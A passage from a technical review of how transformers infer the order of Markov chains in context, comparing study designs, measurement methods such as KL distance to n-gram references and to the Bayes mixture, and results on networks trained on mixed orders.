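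The choice of orders also affects how easy they are to tell apart. With three symbols, an order-2 table has 12 more free parameters than an order-1 table, and an order-3 table has 48 more. Each unneeded parameter that a predictor must estimate from the sequence lowers the higher order's probability, so an order-1 sequence is easier to tell from order 3 than from order 2.

### Alphabet and length

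In a prompt of T symbols, each history of length k appears T / V^k times on average, where V is the alphabet size. With three symbols and a prompt length of 300, this is about 100 times at order 1, 33 at order 2 and 11 at order 3. Whether this is enough depends on the alphabet size, because a row of the transition matrix with more entries needs more observations.

The table below shows how much visits to a history improve prediction under the uniform Dirichlet prior. Without any data, the best prediction gives every symbol equal probability. Knowing the true transition probabilities would reduce the loss by an average of 0.28 bits per symbol with two symbols, 0.38 with three and 0.52 with eight. The last column gives the share of this reduction that the add-one rule achieves by the end of the prompt, if histories are about equally common.

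| Symbols | Length | Order | Visits per history | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 100 | 96% |
| 3 | 300 | 2 | 33 | 90% |
| 3 | 300 | 3 | 11 | 75% |
| 8 | 192 | 1 | 24 | 72% |
| 8 | 192 | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 8 | 192 | 3 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 2 | 192 | 5 | 6 | 71% |
| 2 | 192 | 10 | 0.2 | 5% |

The last five rows are settings from a second experiment, in which Yan and colleagues repeated their pool-size study at higher orders. They again trained each network on only one order. With eight symbols, the changeover from retrieval to estimation came at about 360 rare chains for order 1, 70 for order 2 and 10 for order 3. Larger transition tables are harder to memorise, and each order-3 table has 3,584 free numbers, compared with 56 at order 1. At orders 4 and 5, no changeover occurred at any pool size. With two symbols, the changeover still occurred at order 10, at about six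 rare chains, down from about 128 at order 3.

Yan and colleagues conclude that a prompt of 192 symbols is too short to estimate a chain beyond order 3 with an alphabet of eight symbols, but long enough for every order up to 10 with an alphabet of two. Judging by how often a prompt visits each history, both limits seem too high. An order-3 chain over eight symbols has 512 histories, so a 192-symbol prompt never reaches most of them. Their own measurements also suggest this, since at orders 2 and 3 the loss on unseen chains stayed close to that of a uniform guess throughout the prompt.

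The changeover can still appear at order 10 because retrieval doesn't need repeat visits to a history. Every transition is evidence about which stored chain produced the prompt, even if its history occurs only once, so retrieval at order 10 is plausible with a very small pool. With larger pools, the comparison is almost uninformative, because ideal estimation at order 10 is an even guess for most histories and a network that had learned nothing would match it quite well. The change of sign may only mark the point where retrieval fails.

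Small alphabets make high orders practical, but they also leave less to learn, which makes competing predictors harder to tell apart. With two symbols, even the true transition table improves on a uniform guess by only 0.28 bits per symbol.

### Independent and linked rows

Under the independent Dirichlet prior, rows are unrelated, even for histories such as 0 1 and 1 1 that end in the same symbol. In language, such rows are related. D'Angelo and colleagues also use a hierarchical Dirichlet prior that links them.

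The construction begins with one distribution over symbols that does not depend on earlier symbols. Each order-1 row is a random variation on this distribution, and each order-2 row is a random variation on the order-1 row for its most recent symbol. A parameter η controls how much a row differs from its parent, the distribution it is based on. If the parent gives a symbol probability 0.6, the symbol's probability in the new row averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 when η = 5 and about 0.07 when η = 50.

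A predictor that has rarely seen the full history can still learn something from shorter ones if the rows of the transition matrix are linked. If the rows are independent, a shorter history helps only when the chain's order is lower. The independent prior is therefore better for studying order, because it rules out the explanation that a network relies on bigrams as a good substitute for rare longer histories.

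Linked rows also make the orders harder to distinguish. In binary chains of order 2 with equally common histories and independent rows, using the second symbol back improves the fit by about 0.15 bits per symbol, or 30 bits over 200 symbols, before subtracting the bits lost to learning the extra rows. When η = 50, the improvement over 200 symbols is only about 1.4 bits.

The hierarchical prior also has a practical drawback because its ideal prediction has no formula as simple as the add-one rule, which is ideal for independent uniform rows. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore compare their networks with the true transition table and with add-constant rules, which are not ideal for this prior.

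The Dirichlet parameter is also part of the prior, and networks adapt to it. Lepage and colleagues trained with a parameter of 0.1, which puts most of a row's probability on a few symbols. Their standard networks did very well near that value, but the error rose considerably on chains with more even rows. The networks also did worse on chains with fewer than the 30 symbols used in training. An experimenter who tests on chains from a different prior may mistake the effect of the mismatch for a failure to infer the order.

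### The first symbol, positions and the loss

A BOS ("beginning of sequence") token is a fixed first symbol that gives an induction head somewhere to attend when nothing matches. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks with and without one, and the choice affects how a network can smooth its counts.

A network also needs information about positions, because attention by itself doesn't distinguish the previous symbol from one fifty places back. D'Angelo and colleagues let each head learn one number for every distance between two positions. Lepage and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues, used rotary encoding, which builds the distance into the comparison between positions. Both methods suit a Markov chain, whose rule refers to the last k symbols wherever they occur. Makkuva and colleagues gave every position its own learned numbers, so their network had to learn that absolute position is irrelevant.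 It did so in the run with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, where the numbers came out the same at every position.

Most of these studies compute the loss on every symbol. In a sequence of 200, half the loss terms come from prompts of fewer than 100 symbols, so the network must learn to predict well from weak evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues compute the loss only on the last prediction. This isolates performance on a full prompt, but it gives one training signal per sequence and doesn't train the network to predict from shorter prompts. For inferring the order, computing the loss on every symbol is more demanding because the ideal weights on the orders change as the prompt grows.

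The table gives the settings of the experiments described above. Each network in it met a single order during training.

| Study | Symbols | Length | Order | Chains in training | Rows | Loss on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makkuva and colleagues | 2 | 1,024 | 1 | One | Chosen by hand | Every symbol |
| Lepage and colleagues | 30 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 to 10,000, or new each time | Independent, parameter 0.1 | Every symbol |
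| Gibson and colleagues | 10 | 256 | 1 | Pools of various sizes | Independent, parameter 1 | Every symbol |
| Yan and colleagues, pool size | 6 | 192 | 1 | 3 common, 0 to 1,024 rare | Independent, parameter 1 | Every symbol |
| Yan and colleagues, higher orders | 8 or 2 | 192 | 1 to 5, or 1 to 10 | 3 common, up to 1,024 rare | Independent, parameter 1 | Every symbol |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | 5 | Various | 2 | New each time | Independent, parameter 1, or hierarchical, η = 5 | Last symbol |

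## Measuring the order a model has inferred

A trained transformer outputs only probabilities for the next symbol, so researchers must infer from them which order it used. They calculate what a bigram counter, a trigram counter and so on would predict from the same prompt, and check which prediction is closest to the transformer's. Edelman and colleagues did this for chains of order 1, comparing the transformer with a uniform guess, unigrams and bigrams. Deora and colleagues extended the comparison to higher orders.

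### The nearest-reference procedure

1. Draw new transition tables of a known order and generate sequences from them.
2. Feed each sequence to the network with its weights frozen, and record its probabilities for the next symbol.
3. From the same prompt, calculate the prediction of each reference: an even guess, unigrams, bigrams, trigrams, tetragrams and pentagrams.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between each reference and the network's output, and average it over many prompts.
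5. Find the reference with the smallest average. Its order is the inferred order.

Deora and colleagues use this list without the unigrams. When they test prompt length, they average over 15 sequences from each of 250 transition tables, or 3,750 prompts. The unigram reference is a little imprecise because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, the long-run symbol frequencies of a random chain follow no simple distribution, so the ideal unigram predictor has no simple formula.

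Take sequence A from earlier, which is 0011 eight times and then 00. Suppose a network gives a 1 a probability of 0.88 as the next symbol. With add-one counts over the whole prompt, the references compare as follows:

| Reference | Counts in the prompt | Chance of a 1 | Divergence in bits, D(reference‖network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | none used | 0.500 | 0.622 |
| Unigram | eighteen 0s, sixteen 1s | 0.472 | 0.704 |
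| Bigram | after 0: nine 0s, eight 1s | 0.474 | 0.699 |
| Trigram | after 0 0: eight 1s | 0.900 | 0.0029 |
| Tetragram | after 1 0 0: seven 1s | 0.889 | 0.0006 |
| Pentagram | after 1 1 0 0: seven 1s | 0.889 | 0.0006 |

(Order 1 gave exactly 1/2 earlier because that comparison left out the first transition.)

The network must be using more than the last symbol, since the bigram reference is about 0.7 bits away. But this prompt doesn't show whether it uses trigrams or tetragrams. The tetragram estimate is slightly closer to the network's output of 0.88 only because 1 0 0 has one fewer completed occurrence than 0 0. If the network had output 0.91, the trigram estimate would have been closer. This is one reason to average over many prompts from random chains, where the higher orders usually give quite different predictions.

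### Zeros and small counts

Deora and colleagues calculate their references from raw counts, without adding one. On sequence A, the raw trigram reference gives a 1 a probability of 1 and a 0 a probability of zero. Its divergence from the network is log₂(1/0.88), or 0.18 bits, if the reference comes first in the formula. If the network comes first, the zero makes the divergence infinite, and the tetragram and pentagram divergences are infinite too. The nearest reference would then be the even guess, at 0.47 bits, although the network gives a 1 a probability of 0.88.

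Deora and colleagues put the reference first, which avoids this problem because a transformer gives every symbol a nonzero probability. An estimate from raw counts is still undefined when the current history has never occurred before.

They also argue that smoothing is negligible once the prompt is much longer than the order, and that its effect hardly depends on the order. The second claim is wrong for the prompts they use. Add-one smoothing gives the uniform distribution a weight of V / (n + V), where V is the number of symbols and n is the number of visits to the current history. This weight grows as n falls. With three symbols and a prompt of 300, it is 3% at order 1, 21% at order 3 (about 11 visits) and about 45% at order 4.

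This makes raw tetragrams a poor stand-in for ideal order-3 prediction. Consider an ideal predictor that knows the order, with rows from the uniform Dirichlet prior. The table gives its average distance from the raw counts of its own order and from an even guess, again with the reference first:

| Order | Visits to the history | Distance from its own raw counts | Distance from an even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
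| 3 | 11 | 0.06 bits | 0.34 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 0.24 bits | 0.22 bits |

At 11 visits the ideal predictor is still much closer to tetragrams, but at four visits, or a prompt of about 108 symbols, it is closer to the even guess. Under this procedure, an ideal order-3 predictor would then appear to have learned nothing. An ideal order-1 predictor with 100 visits, by contrast, is only about 0.002 bits from the raw bigrams. Add-one references remove the problem because an ideal predictor's distance from its own formula is zero.

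### When different orders make the same prediction

On sequences from an order-1 chain, trigrams, tetragrams and pentagrams estimate the same probabilities as bigrams but from fewer observations, so their estimates converge to those of the bigrams as the prompt grows. With three symbols, the divergence between raw tetragrams and raw bigrams is roughly 35/T bits for a prompt of T symbols, or about 0.12 bits at 300 symbols and 0.001 at 30,000. At the longer length, a network that always counted tetragrams would be practically indistinguishable from one that had inferred order 1.

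Only short prompts can separate the two, and Deora and colleagues test them. On order-1 sequences, their network's divergence from bigrams stays low at every length, while its divergence from tetragrams is large in short prompts and falls steadily as prompts get longer. They take the early gap as further evidence that the network prefers the simpler explanation. But part of that gap would appear for any sensible predictor, because raw tetragrams from a short prompt are far from even ideal order-3 prediction. The low divergence from bigrams is better evidence, since a tetragram counter wouldn't match the bigrams that well on a short prompt.

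Even some long prompts hardly separate the orders. After sequence B (00010111 four times, then 00), add-one counts over the whole prompt put the probability that the next symbol is 1 at 0.47 under order 1 and 0.50 under order 2. A network that ignored the prompt and guessed evenly would make nearly the same prediction. Earlier positions in the same sequence are more useful. After the first nine symbols, the probability of a 1 is 1/2 under order 1 and 2/3 under order 2. A transformer makes a prediction at every position, so recording only the last one loses most of the evidence.

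The procedure also assigns a single order when the best prediction averages over several. After the twelve symbols 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1, the Bayes mixture over orders 0 to 3 gives a 1 a probability of 0.42. The closest single-order prediction is order 1's, at 3/7 or about 0.43. The procedure would therefore assign order 1 to a perfect predictor, even though order 1 has a posterior probability of only 0.21 and order 3 has 0.44.

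Averaging over prompts doesn't solve this. A network that used bigrams on 60% of prompts and tetragrams on the rest would be selecting an order for each prompt, but it could get the same inferred order as a network that blended the two on every prompt.

### Distance to the Bayes mixture

The Bayes mixture is a better reference because it already contains the right amount of hedging. It also has a useful connection to the loss. Suppose we draw an order and a table from the training distribution and generate a prompt. Given only the prompt, the next symbol follows the mixture's probabilities exactly, since the mixture averages over every chain that could have produced the prompt. It follows that

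average loss of the network = average loss of the mixture + average D(mixture‖network)

so the difference between the two losses on the same sequences is an estimate of the divergence. The equation holds only if the test sequences have the same prior as the training data, including the proportions of the orders. If the experimenter tests on order-1 sequences alone, a network can beat the mixture by leaning too far towards order 1.

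Deora and colleagues use the mixture to explain their results, but they report divergences from single-order counts. These can show that a network's predictions shift towards the right order, but not that the shift happens at the right prompt length or by the right amount.

A small distance from the mixture also needs a baseline. If the orders in the training data give similar predictions, a network that always used the highest order would also be close to the mixture. The experimenter should therefore measure how far single-order predictors are from the mixture on the same prompts, and credit the network with inferring the order only if it is clearly closer than all of them.

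### Fitting the weights

A distance doesn't show what kind of error the network makes. We could learn more by finding the weights on the different orders that best reproduce its output.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, do something similar for a different choice. They train transformers on a limited set of tasks and ask whether the predictions come from memorised tasks or from a general method. In their simplest task, the network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next colour. One reference assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, and the other allows for any urn. They place the network between the two with a relative distance:

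½ × (1 + [d(network, general) − d(network, memorised)] / d(general, memorised))

This measure is 0 when the network matches the general method and 1 when it matches the memorised tasks. The network's output is then modelled as a weighted average of the two references. A formula with three fitted parameters sets the weights from the amount of training and the number of tasks, and it also predicts the outputs of networks left out of the fit.

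The weights in that model describe a network at one stage of its training. For Markov order they would have to change from prompt to prompt, so the version described here is a proposal for adapting the idea. With two symbols and two candidate orders, the calculation is short. If the network gives a 1 a probability m, and orders 1 and 2 give it q₁ and q₂, the weight on order 2 is

w = (m − q₁) / (q₂ − q₁)

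On sequence A, with m = 0.88, this is (0.88 − 0.474) / (0.9 − 0.474), or about 0.95. The calculated posterior favours order 2 by millions to one. The nearest reference would therefore be the right one, although the network still gave about 5% of the weight to an order that the data had practically ruled out. (It might instead have smoothed its trigram counts a little too strongly. One probability isn't enough to tell these errors apart.)

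On sequence B, the two orders' predictions differ by only 0.026, so a change of 0.01 in the network's output would shift the fitted weight by nearly 0.4. A prediction over V symbols also contains only V − 1 free numbers and can determine at most V − 1 free weights, so three symbols are enough for at most three candidate orders. An experimenter could avoid both problems by grouping prompts with similar calculated posteriors and fitting one set of weights to each group. If the posterior of order 1 is around 0.75 in a group, the fitted weight should be around 0.75 too. If a network switched abruptly between orders, its fitted weight would jump as the posterior increased instead of rising gradually with it.

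Feder and Urbanke suggest a related comparison for families of sources, using prompts where the evidence is evenly balanced. If the network's weights differ from the Bayesian weights on these prompts, the difference could reveal a preference for simple predictors that comes from the transformer's architecture rather than its training data.

### Changing only the older symbols

Another approach is to edit the prompt and see whether the prediction changes. If a network uses only the last symbol, changing the one before it should hardly matter, apart from a small change in the counts. If it uses the last two, the same edit makes it consult a different row of the table. These are the add-one predictions for a 1 after three versions of sequence A:

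| Prompt | Bigram | Trigram | Tetragram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ending in 1 0 0 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Second-last symbol changed, ending in 1 1 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Third-last symbol changed, ending in 0 0 0 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The first edit separates order 1 from the higher orders by a wide margin. The second separates trigrams from tetragrams, which the original prompt couldn't do.

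Edits also change the evidence about the order. The second edit creates the first case in which a 0 follows 0 0, so the posterior must be recalculated for the new prompt. A fair test compares the network's new output with the Bayes mixture on the edited sequence, not with the network's earlier output.

Sequences A and B are a matched pair that serves the same purpose. They have the same bigram counts and end in the same two symbols, so a predictor that used only bigram counts would give the same output for both. A predictor that used trigram counts would predict a 1 with probability 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B. Any large difference between a network's outputs for A and B would show that it uses more than bigram counts, and this test doesn't require choosing a reference or a direction for the KL divergence.

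### Feder and Urbanke's tests against the Bayesian ideal

Feder and Urbanke apply the strictest Bayesian test in this line of work. They calculate the ideal predictor for each kind of source, work out how it would behave in unfamiliar situations, and test whether a trained transformer behaves the same way. The ideal predictor, which they call informed Bayes, is given the family of sources and the prior but not the parameters of the particular sequence. They run both predictors on the same sequences and measure the gap between them in bits per symbol.

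All their Markov sources have order 1, and the coin flips have order 0. The study therefore tests whether a network can infer other kinds of structure, not whether it can infer the order of a chain. Apart from the coins, the sources are:

- **Product sources.** Each symbol stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own chain. With 64 symbols for 8 × 8 pairs, a predictor that knows this has to learn 112 free numbers instead of 4,032. In a harder version with 16 symbols, the assignment of pairs to symbols is hidden and changes with every sequence.
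- **Shared-base sources.** All 64 rows of the table are variations on one unknown list of symbol frequencies, so what follows one symbol carries information about what follows another.
- **Uniform-base sources.** The rows share only a parameter called depth, which controls how strongly they concentrate on a few symbols.
- **Pooled sources.** Each sequence comes from one of the three 64-symbol families above, with equal probability.

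The hidden assignment shows why it is useful to compare transformers with simpler predictors. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal predictor's loss was 0.038 bits higher than the loss of a predictor that knew the true probabilities. Measured against the same baseline, the excess loss was 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. It was 0.143 and 0.134 bits for two-layer transformers in two training runs, so they showed no sign of using the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits in both runs.

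Even these networks were 0.022 to 0.025 bits from the ideal after 256 symbols. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this is the hardest stage because the evidence has narrowed down the possible assignments, but not to a single one. A network that has to infer the order might face the same difficulty at lengths where two orders are about equally probable.

Pooled training comes closest in form to a mixture of orders, because the ideal prediction is an average over the three families, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After four symbols, two-layer networks were 0.020 and 0.019 bits from this ideal, and four-layer networks were 0.005 and 0.003 bits from it. The agreement is close, but this part of the problem is easy. Not knowing the family can add at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the ideal predictor's total loss over a whole sequence. After four predictions it had added only 0.18 bits, so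 the evidence had barely begun to separate the families. Feder and Urbanke also ran longer prompts, but they calculated the ideal for those on only 64 sequences per family.

In four further tests, they kept the weights fixed and compared the network with the ideal in more demanding situations:

| Test | Ideal predictor, bits | Transformer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss after scrambling the symbols of a product source | 2.299 | 2.309 |
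| Added loss when both chains change mid-sequence | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Gain over an even guess when a symbol appears for the first time | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Gain from the order in which symbols appear | 0.262 | 0.263 |

For the first test, Feder and Urbanke randomly relabelled the 64 symbols of a product source, which made the two values in each pair depend on each other. A network that had learned to treat the values separately couldn't use this dependence, however long the prompt. The scrambled source has an unavoidable loss of 3.108 bits per symbol, while the best predictor with two separate chains loses 5.345 bits, so the predicted extra loss in an endless sequence is 2.237 bits. Feder and Urbanke compared this with the transformer's 2.309 bits, but after 1,024 symbols the ideal predictor's extra loss was still 2.299 bits, so the transformer was 0.010 bits from the ideal. This is strong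 evidence that the network had learned the structure of its training family, because a general bigram counter would eventually have no extra loss. The match was much worse early on, with the two-layer network 0.209 bits from the ideal after 32 symbols.

In the second test, one or both of the two chains got a new transition table after 256 symbols. The ideal predictor's added loss is twice as large when both change. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's added loss was 0.173 bits for one change and 0.350 for two. The predicted loss for two changes was 0.345 bits, but this is twice the transformer's own added loss for one change, so only the factor of two came from the Bayesian calculation. As Feder and Urbanke acknowledge, any predictor that treated the two values separately and in the same way would show the same doubling. The ideal predictor's added loss, 0.355 bits, is the better comparison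 for the size of the transformer's loss.

They also warn that matching the ideal predictor's loss doesn't prove that a network calculates a posterior, because it could reach nearly the same predictions another way. Which method it uses is a question for studies of its internal circuits.

The last test also bears on order, because a shared-base source has order 0 at depth 0, where all its rows are identical and its symbols are therefore independent. To measure what a network gains from order-1 statistics, Feder and Urbanke trained one four-layer network on normal sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn only symbol frequencies. At depth 3, where the last symbol matters, the network trained on normal sequences did better by 0.263 bits after 64 symbols, almost exactly as predicted. At depth 0 it did worse, as the ideal predictor also does when it has to allow for the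 possibility that the source has order 1. After 32 symbols, the ideal predictor did worse by 0.031 bits for this reason, and the transformers by about twice as much, 0.067 and 0.061 bits in two runs.

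## What transformers do when trained on several orders

Deora and colleagues mixed two orders in a single training run. For each training sequence, they picked one of the two orders with equal probability, drew a new transition table of that order from the uniform Dirichlet prior, and generated the sequence from it. Nothing in the sequence marked its order. They did this for two pairs of orders:

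| | Orders 1 and 3 | Orders 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 3 | 3 |
| Sequence length | 300 | 200 |
| Layers | 6 | 2 |
| Attention heads | 6 | 20 |
| Width | 192 | 320 |

Both networks were small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They encoded the distance between tokens rather than each token's absolute position. Each training step used 32 sequences.

After enough training, the first network's predictions on unseen chains were closest to bigram predictions when the true order was 1 and to tetragram predictions when it was 3. The second network's predictions were closest to bigram predictions on order-1 sequences and to trigram predictions on order-2 sequences. Neither network used the higher order for every sequence, although a higher-order table can represent an order-1 chain exactly.

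A network has to succeed on both order-1 and order-3 sequences to show that it infers the order. When Deora and colleagues varied the width of the six-layer network, the version with width 30 learned bigrams on order-1 sequences but failed to learn tetragrams on order-3 sequences. All the wider versions eventually learned both. If the width-30 network had been tested only on order-1 sequences, it would have seemed to infer the order.

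The second network's predictions stayed closest to the statistics of the correct order when the researchers changed the prompt length. On order-1 sequences, its predictions were closer to bigram than to trigram statistics, and this gap grew as the prompts got shorter. Any good order-1 predictor would show much the same pattern, as with the tetragram gap described earlier.

### The Bayesian explanation in numbers

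Deora and colleagues explain the result by assuming that a network with enough training behaves like the Bayes mixture over the two orders. In a long prompt, one order gets nearly all of the posterior probability, so the mixture's predictions nearly match those based on that order's counts alone. They use the BIC trade-off between fit and penalty to show that this is the correct order.

This argument is about very long prompts, and 300 symbols may not be long enough. The table estimates the evidence at that length from the exact marginal likelihoods, assuming that all histories are equally common. Individual chains can differ from these averages by tens of bits. The table includes orders 2 and 4 because Deora and colleagues later used them to test a network trained only on orders 1 and 3.

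| True order | Better fit of order 3 over order 1, bits per symbol | Average lead after 300 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Order 1 by about 42 bits |
| 2 | 0.26 | Order 3 by about 33 bits |
| 3 | 0.34 | Order 3 by about 58 bits |
| 4 | 0.11 | Order 3 by about 9 bits |

When the true order is 3, for example, order 3 gains about 102 bits over order 1 from its better fit to the whole sequence. It loses about 56 bits learning its 27 rows, while order 1 loses about 12 bits learning its three, so order 3 leads by 58 bits. For a typical sequence of either training order, the ideal predictor therefore assigns nearly all its probability to the correct order, and the network's choices agree with it.

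At this length, BIC would wrongly select order 1 for a typical order-3 sequence. Its extra penalty for order 3 (the 137 natural-log units calculated earlier) is 198 bits, but the best order-3 table fits such a sequence only about 140 bits better than the best order-1 table. BIC would thus favour order 1 by nearly 60 bits, and would select order 3 only once the sequence was a little over 500 symbols long. A network that followed BIC would have used bigrams on the order-3 sequences in this experiment. The results support the exact Bayesian calculation, and BIC is useful only as a rough explanation of why that calculation works.

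### Sequences of an order missing from training

Deora and colleagues also trained a network on sequences of 400 symbols from chains of orders 1 and 3, then tested it on orders 1 to 4. On prompts of at least 200 symbols, it again matched bigrams at order 1 and tetragrams at order 3. It also used tetragrams at order 4, where pentagrams would have been correct.

The order-2 results were less clear. The network did not use bigrams, but its predictions weren't clearly closest to either trigrams or tetragrams. At 300 symbols, the relative gap between the nearest and second-nearest references was only 0.107 on order-2 sequences, compared with 1.618 on order-1 sequences and 1.074 on order-3 sequences.

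On order-4 sequences, an ideal predictor that allows only for orders 1 and 3 should usually choose order 3, as the network did. The predictor then loses about 0.26 bits per symbol by ignoring the fourth symbol back, however long the prompt becomes. This resembles the lasting loss that Feder and Urbanke measured on their scrambled sources.

On order-2 sequences the ideal predictor should usually choose order 3 as well, with an average lead of 33 bits. This costs nothing in the long run, because an order-3 table can represent an order-2 chain. We might then expect a clear match with tetragrams, but the comparison with raw counts would hardly show one. The table gives the approximate distances, in bits, from the raw trigrams and tetragrams for two predictors on order-2 sequences of 300 symbols:

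| Predictor | Distance from raw trigrams | Distance from raw tetragrams |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one trigrams | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Add-one tetragrams | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A predictor that used only order 3 would be almost equally far from the two references, again because of the smoothing of small counts. On prompts shorter than about 160 symbols, it would even be closer to the raw trigrams, although it never counts them.

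Deora and colleagues give no formula for the relative gap. The two natural choices are to divide the difference between the two distances by the smaller one or by their average. Both are shown below for a predictor that uses add-one bigrams on order-1 sequences and add-one tetragrams on the others.

| Sequences | Two smallest distances, bits | Gap / smaller | Gap / average | Measured in the network |
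|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0.0017 and 0.033 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.618 |
| Order 3 | 0.062 and 0.236 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.074 |
| Order 2 | 0.062 and 0.083 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.107 |

If the divisor was the average, the network is close to the ideal on both training orders. If it was the smaller distance, the network is well short of the ideal on order-1 sequences, where the ideal predictor is almost the same as the raw bigrams. The choice makes little difference for order 2.

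The network's order-2 gap is smaller than 0.3, but the ideal predictor doesn't always choose order 3. It still favors order 1 after 300 symbols if the second symbol back adds less than about 0.15 bits of information per symbol, which is roughly estimated to happen in one order-2 chain in ten. If a predictor uses bigrams on a tenth of the prompts and add-one tetragrams on the rest, the expected gap falls to about 0.1.

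So the ambiguous result fits the ideal predictor, but only roughly, because histories in random chains aren't equally common. It also rules out that the network had simply worked out order 2, because a trigram counter would be about ten times as far from tetragrams as from trigrams. The result can't rule out a network that blends trigrams with tetragrams on every prompt. Distinguishing that possibility from the ideal predictor would require comparing the network with add-one tetragrams.

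### Training on the higher order alone

Deora and colleagues also trained one network only on order-3 chains and another only on order-2 chains, and tested both on order-1 sequences. Both networks continued to use the statistics of the order they had trained on, and neither network's predictions were closest to bigram statistics.

Switching to bigrams would have helped. On an order-1 sequence of 300 symbols, an add-one tetragram predictor has a total loss about 42 bits higher than an add-one bigram predictor. But training on order 3 alone does not push a network to learn the switch.

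On order-1 sequences, an ideal order-3 predictor would be about 0.06 bits from raw tetragrams, 0.08 from trigrams and 0.09 from bigrams. The test result agrees with this ranking, but the margins are again narrow, and the ranking would reverse on much shorter prompts.

The same thing happened in linear regression. The network is given examples, each with d input numbers and an output, and has to predict the output for new inputs. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a hidden weight. In the full version of the task, all d weights can be nonzero, and in the simple version, half of them are zero. If the network has been given more than d/2 examples but fewer than d, many sets of weights fit them perfectly, including the set with the zeros. Networks trained on both versions made predictions much closer to the ones that set gives. Networks trained only on the full version did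 not, even when the examples came from the simple one.

When half of the d weights are enough to fit more than d/2 examples exactly, an ideal predictor would be certain of the simple version, because this would practically never happen if all d weights were drawn at random. The evidence in Markov chains is never this conclusive, since an order-3 chain can always produce a sequence that looks like order 1.

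The finding that transformers fail to use bigrams after order-3 training applies to transition matrices with independently drawn rows. Under the hierarchical prior of D'Angelo and colleagues, an ideal predictor would use shorter histories even if every training chain had the same order.

### Proportions and batch size

In the main experiments, half of the training sequences had order 1. Deora and colleagues then varied this share from 0.1 to 0.9 in the mixture of orders 1 and 3. The networks learned bigrams for order-1 sequences even when these were rare. As the share rose, learning tetragrams for order-3 sequences became harder and took more training steps. When the share was high, the networks tended to use something like bigrams for sequences of both orders.

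A prior favoring order 1 would be far too weak to explain this. Going from equal shares to a mixture with nine order-1 sequences in ten multiplies the ideal predictor's prior odds for order 1 by nine, a change of 3.2 bits. A typical order-3 sequence of 300 symbols provides 58 bits of evidence. An ideal predictor trained on the most uneven mixture would therefore still use tetragrams at the end of nearly every order-3 prompt.

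The failures must therefore come from incomplete learning. Larger batches support this, because with 64 sequences per step instead of 32, networks could learn tetragrams at higher shares of order-1 sequences. Batch size doesn't change the ideal predictor at all. (At the same number of steps, a network with the larger batch has also seen twice as many sequences, so the benefit may come from the extra data.)

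This is difficult partly because rare sequences contribute little to the average loss. Using tetragrams instead of bigrams on order-3 sequences lowers the loss on them by about 0.19 bits per symbol. That lowers the average loss by 0.1 bits if half of the sequences have order 3, but by only 0.019 bits if a tenth do. Rarity can't be the whole reason, though, because the networks reliably learned to use bigrams instead of tetragrams on order-1 sequences when only a tenth of the sequences had order 1, which lowers the average loss by just 0.014 bits. Tetragrams are probably also harder to learn, since a network must match three symbols at once and has fewer matches to learn from.

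### Depth, width and recurrent networks

Tetragram learning failed at width 30. Above that width, wider six-layer networks learned both kinds of statistics in fewer steps. The trend was weaker in networks with 8 layers of 8 heads each and 12 layers of 12 heads each.

Deora and colleagues trained two-layer networks on orders 1 and 3, with a varying number of heads in the first layer and one in the second. These networks' predictions on order-3 sequences were not as close to tetragrams as those of the deeper networks, although more heads made learning faster. Two layers are in principle enough to count tetragrams, since *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can represent the counts for a chain of any order. The match may have been weaker because training stopped short of that solution, or because the networks also had to select which counts to use.

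Deora and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. LSTMs could also infer the order, but needed much more capacity than transformers to do so consistently. The researchers describe this as a weaker form of the same bias towards simplicity.

A simpler explanation for a small LSTM's failure to infer the order is that it may not have enough memory for the statistics it needs. To use tetragrams with three symbols, an LSTM must in effect keep 81 running counts, one for every combination of a history and a next symbol. A transformer can look back at the prompt and count only what followed the current history. If lack of memory is the cause, the failure doesn't show which explanation of the sequence an LSTM favours when it can represent both.

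### More than two orders

Deora and colleagues used only two orders because they expected more to add little insight. But a network trained on orders 1 and 3 has to determine only whether the two older symbols matter. A network trained on orders 1, 2 and 3 would have to distinguish order 2 from both 1 and 3. Its training would also include order-2 sequences, so to follow the ideal predictor it would have to match trigrams closely on them, which the network trained on orders 1 and 3 did not do.

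*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) uses a much broader mixture of binary sources, in which some histories can be longer than others. A tree describes which histories matter. At each point in the tree, a fair coin decides whether the history is long enough or needs one more symbol, up to a maximum length. The longest history in the tree is the order of the chain. If the maximum is greater than 3, the orders have these probabilities:

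| Order | Share of sources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 4.6% |
| 4 or more | 25.8% |

Context-tree weighting computes the Bayes mixture for these sources. According to Feder and Urbanke, transformers and LSTMs trained on such sources both reach the mixture's loss.

This is good evidence that networks can handle many orders at once, but a single average loss doesn't show how well they tell particular orders apart. Half of the sources are biased coins and only about one in fourteen has order 2, so a network could often confuse orders 2 and 3 with little effect on the average.

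### Is the preference for simplicity built in?

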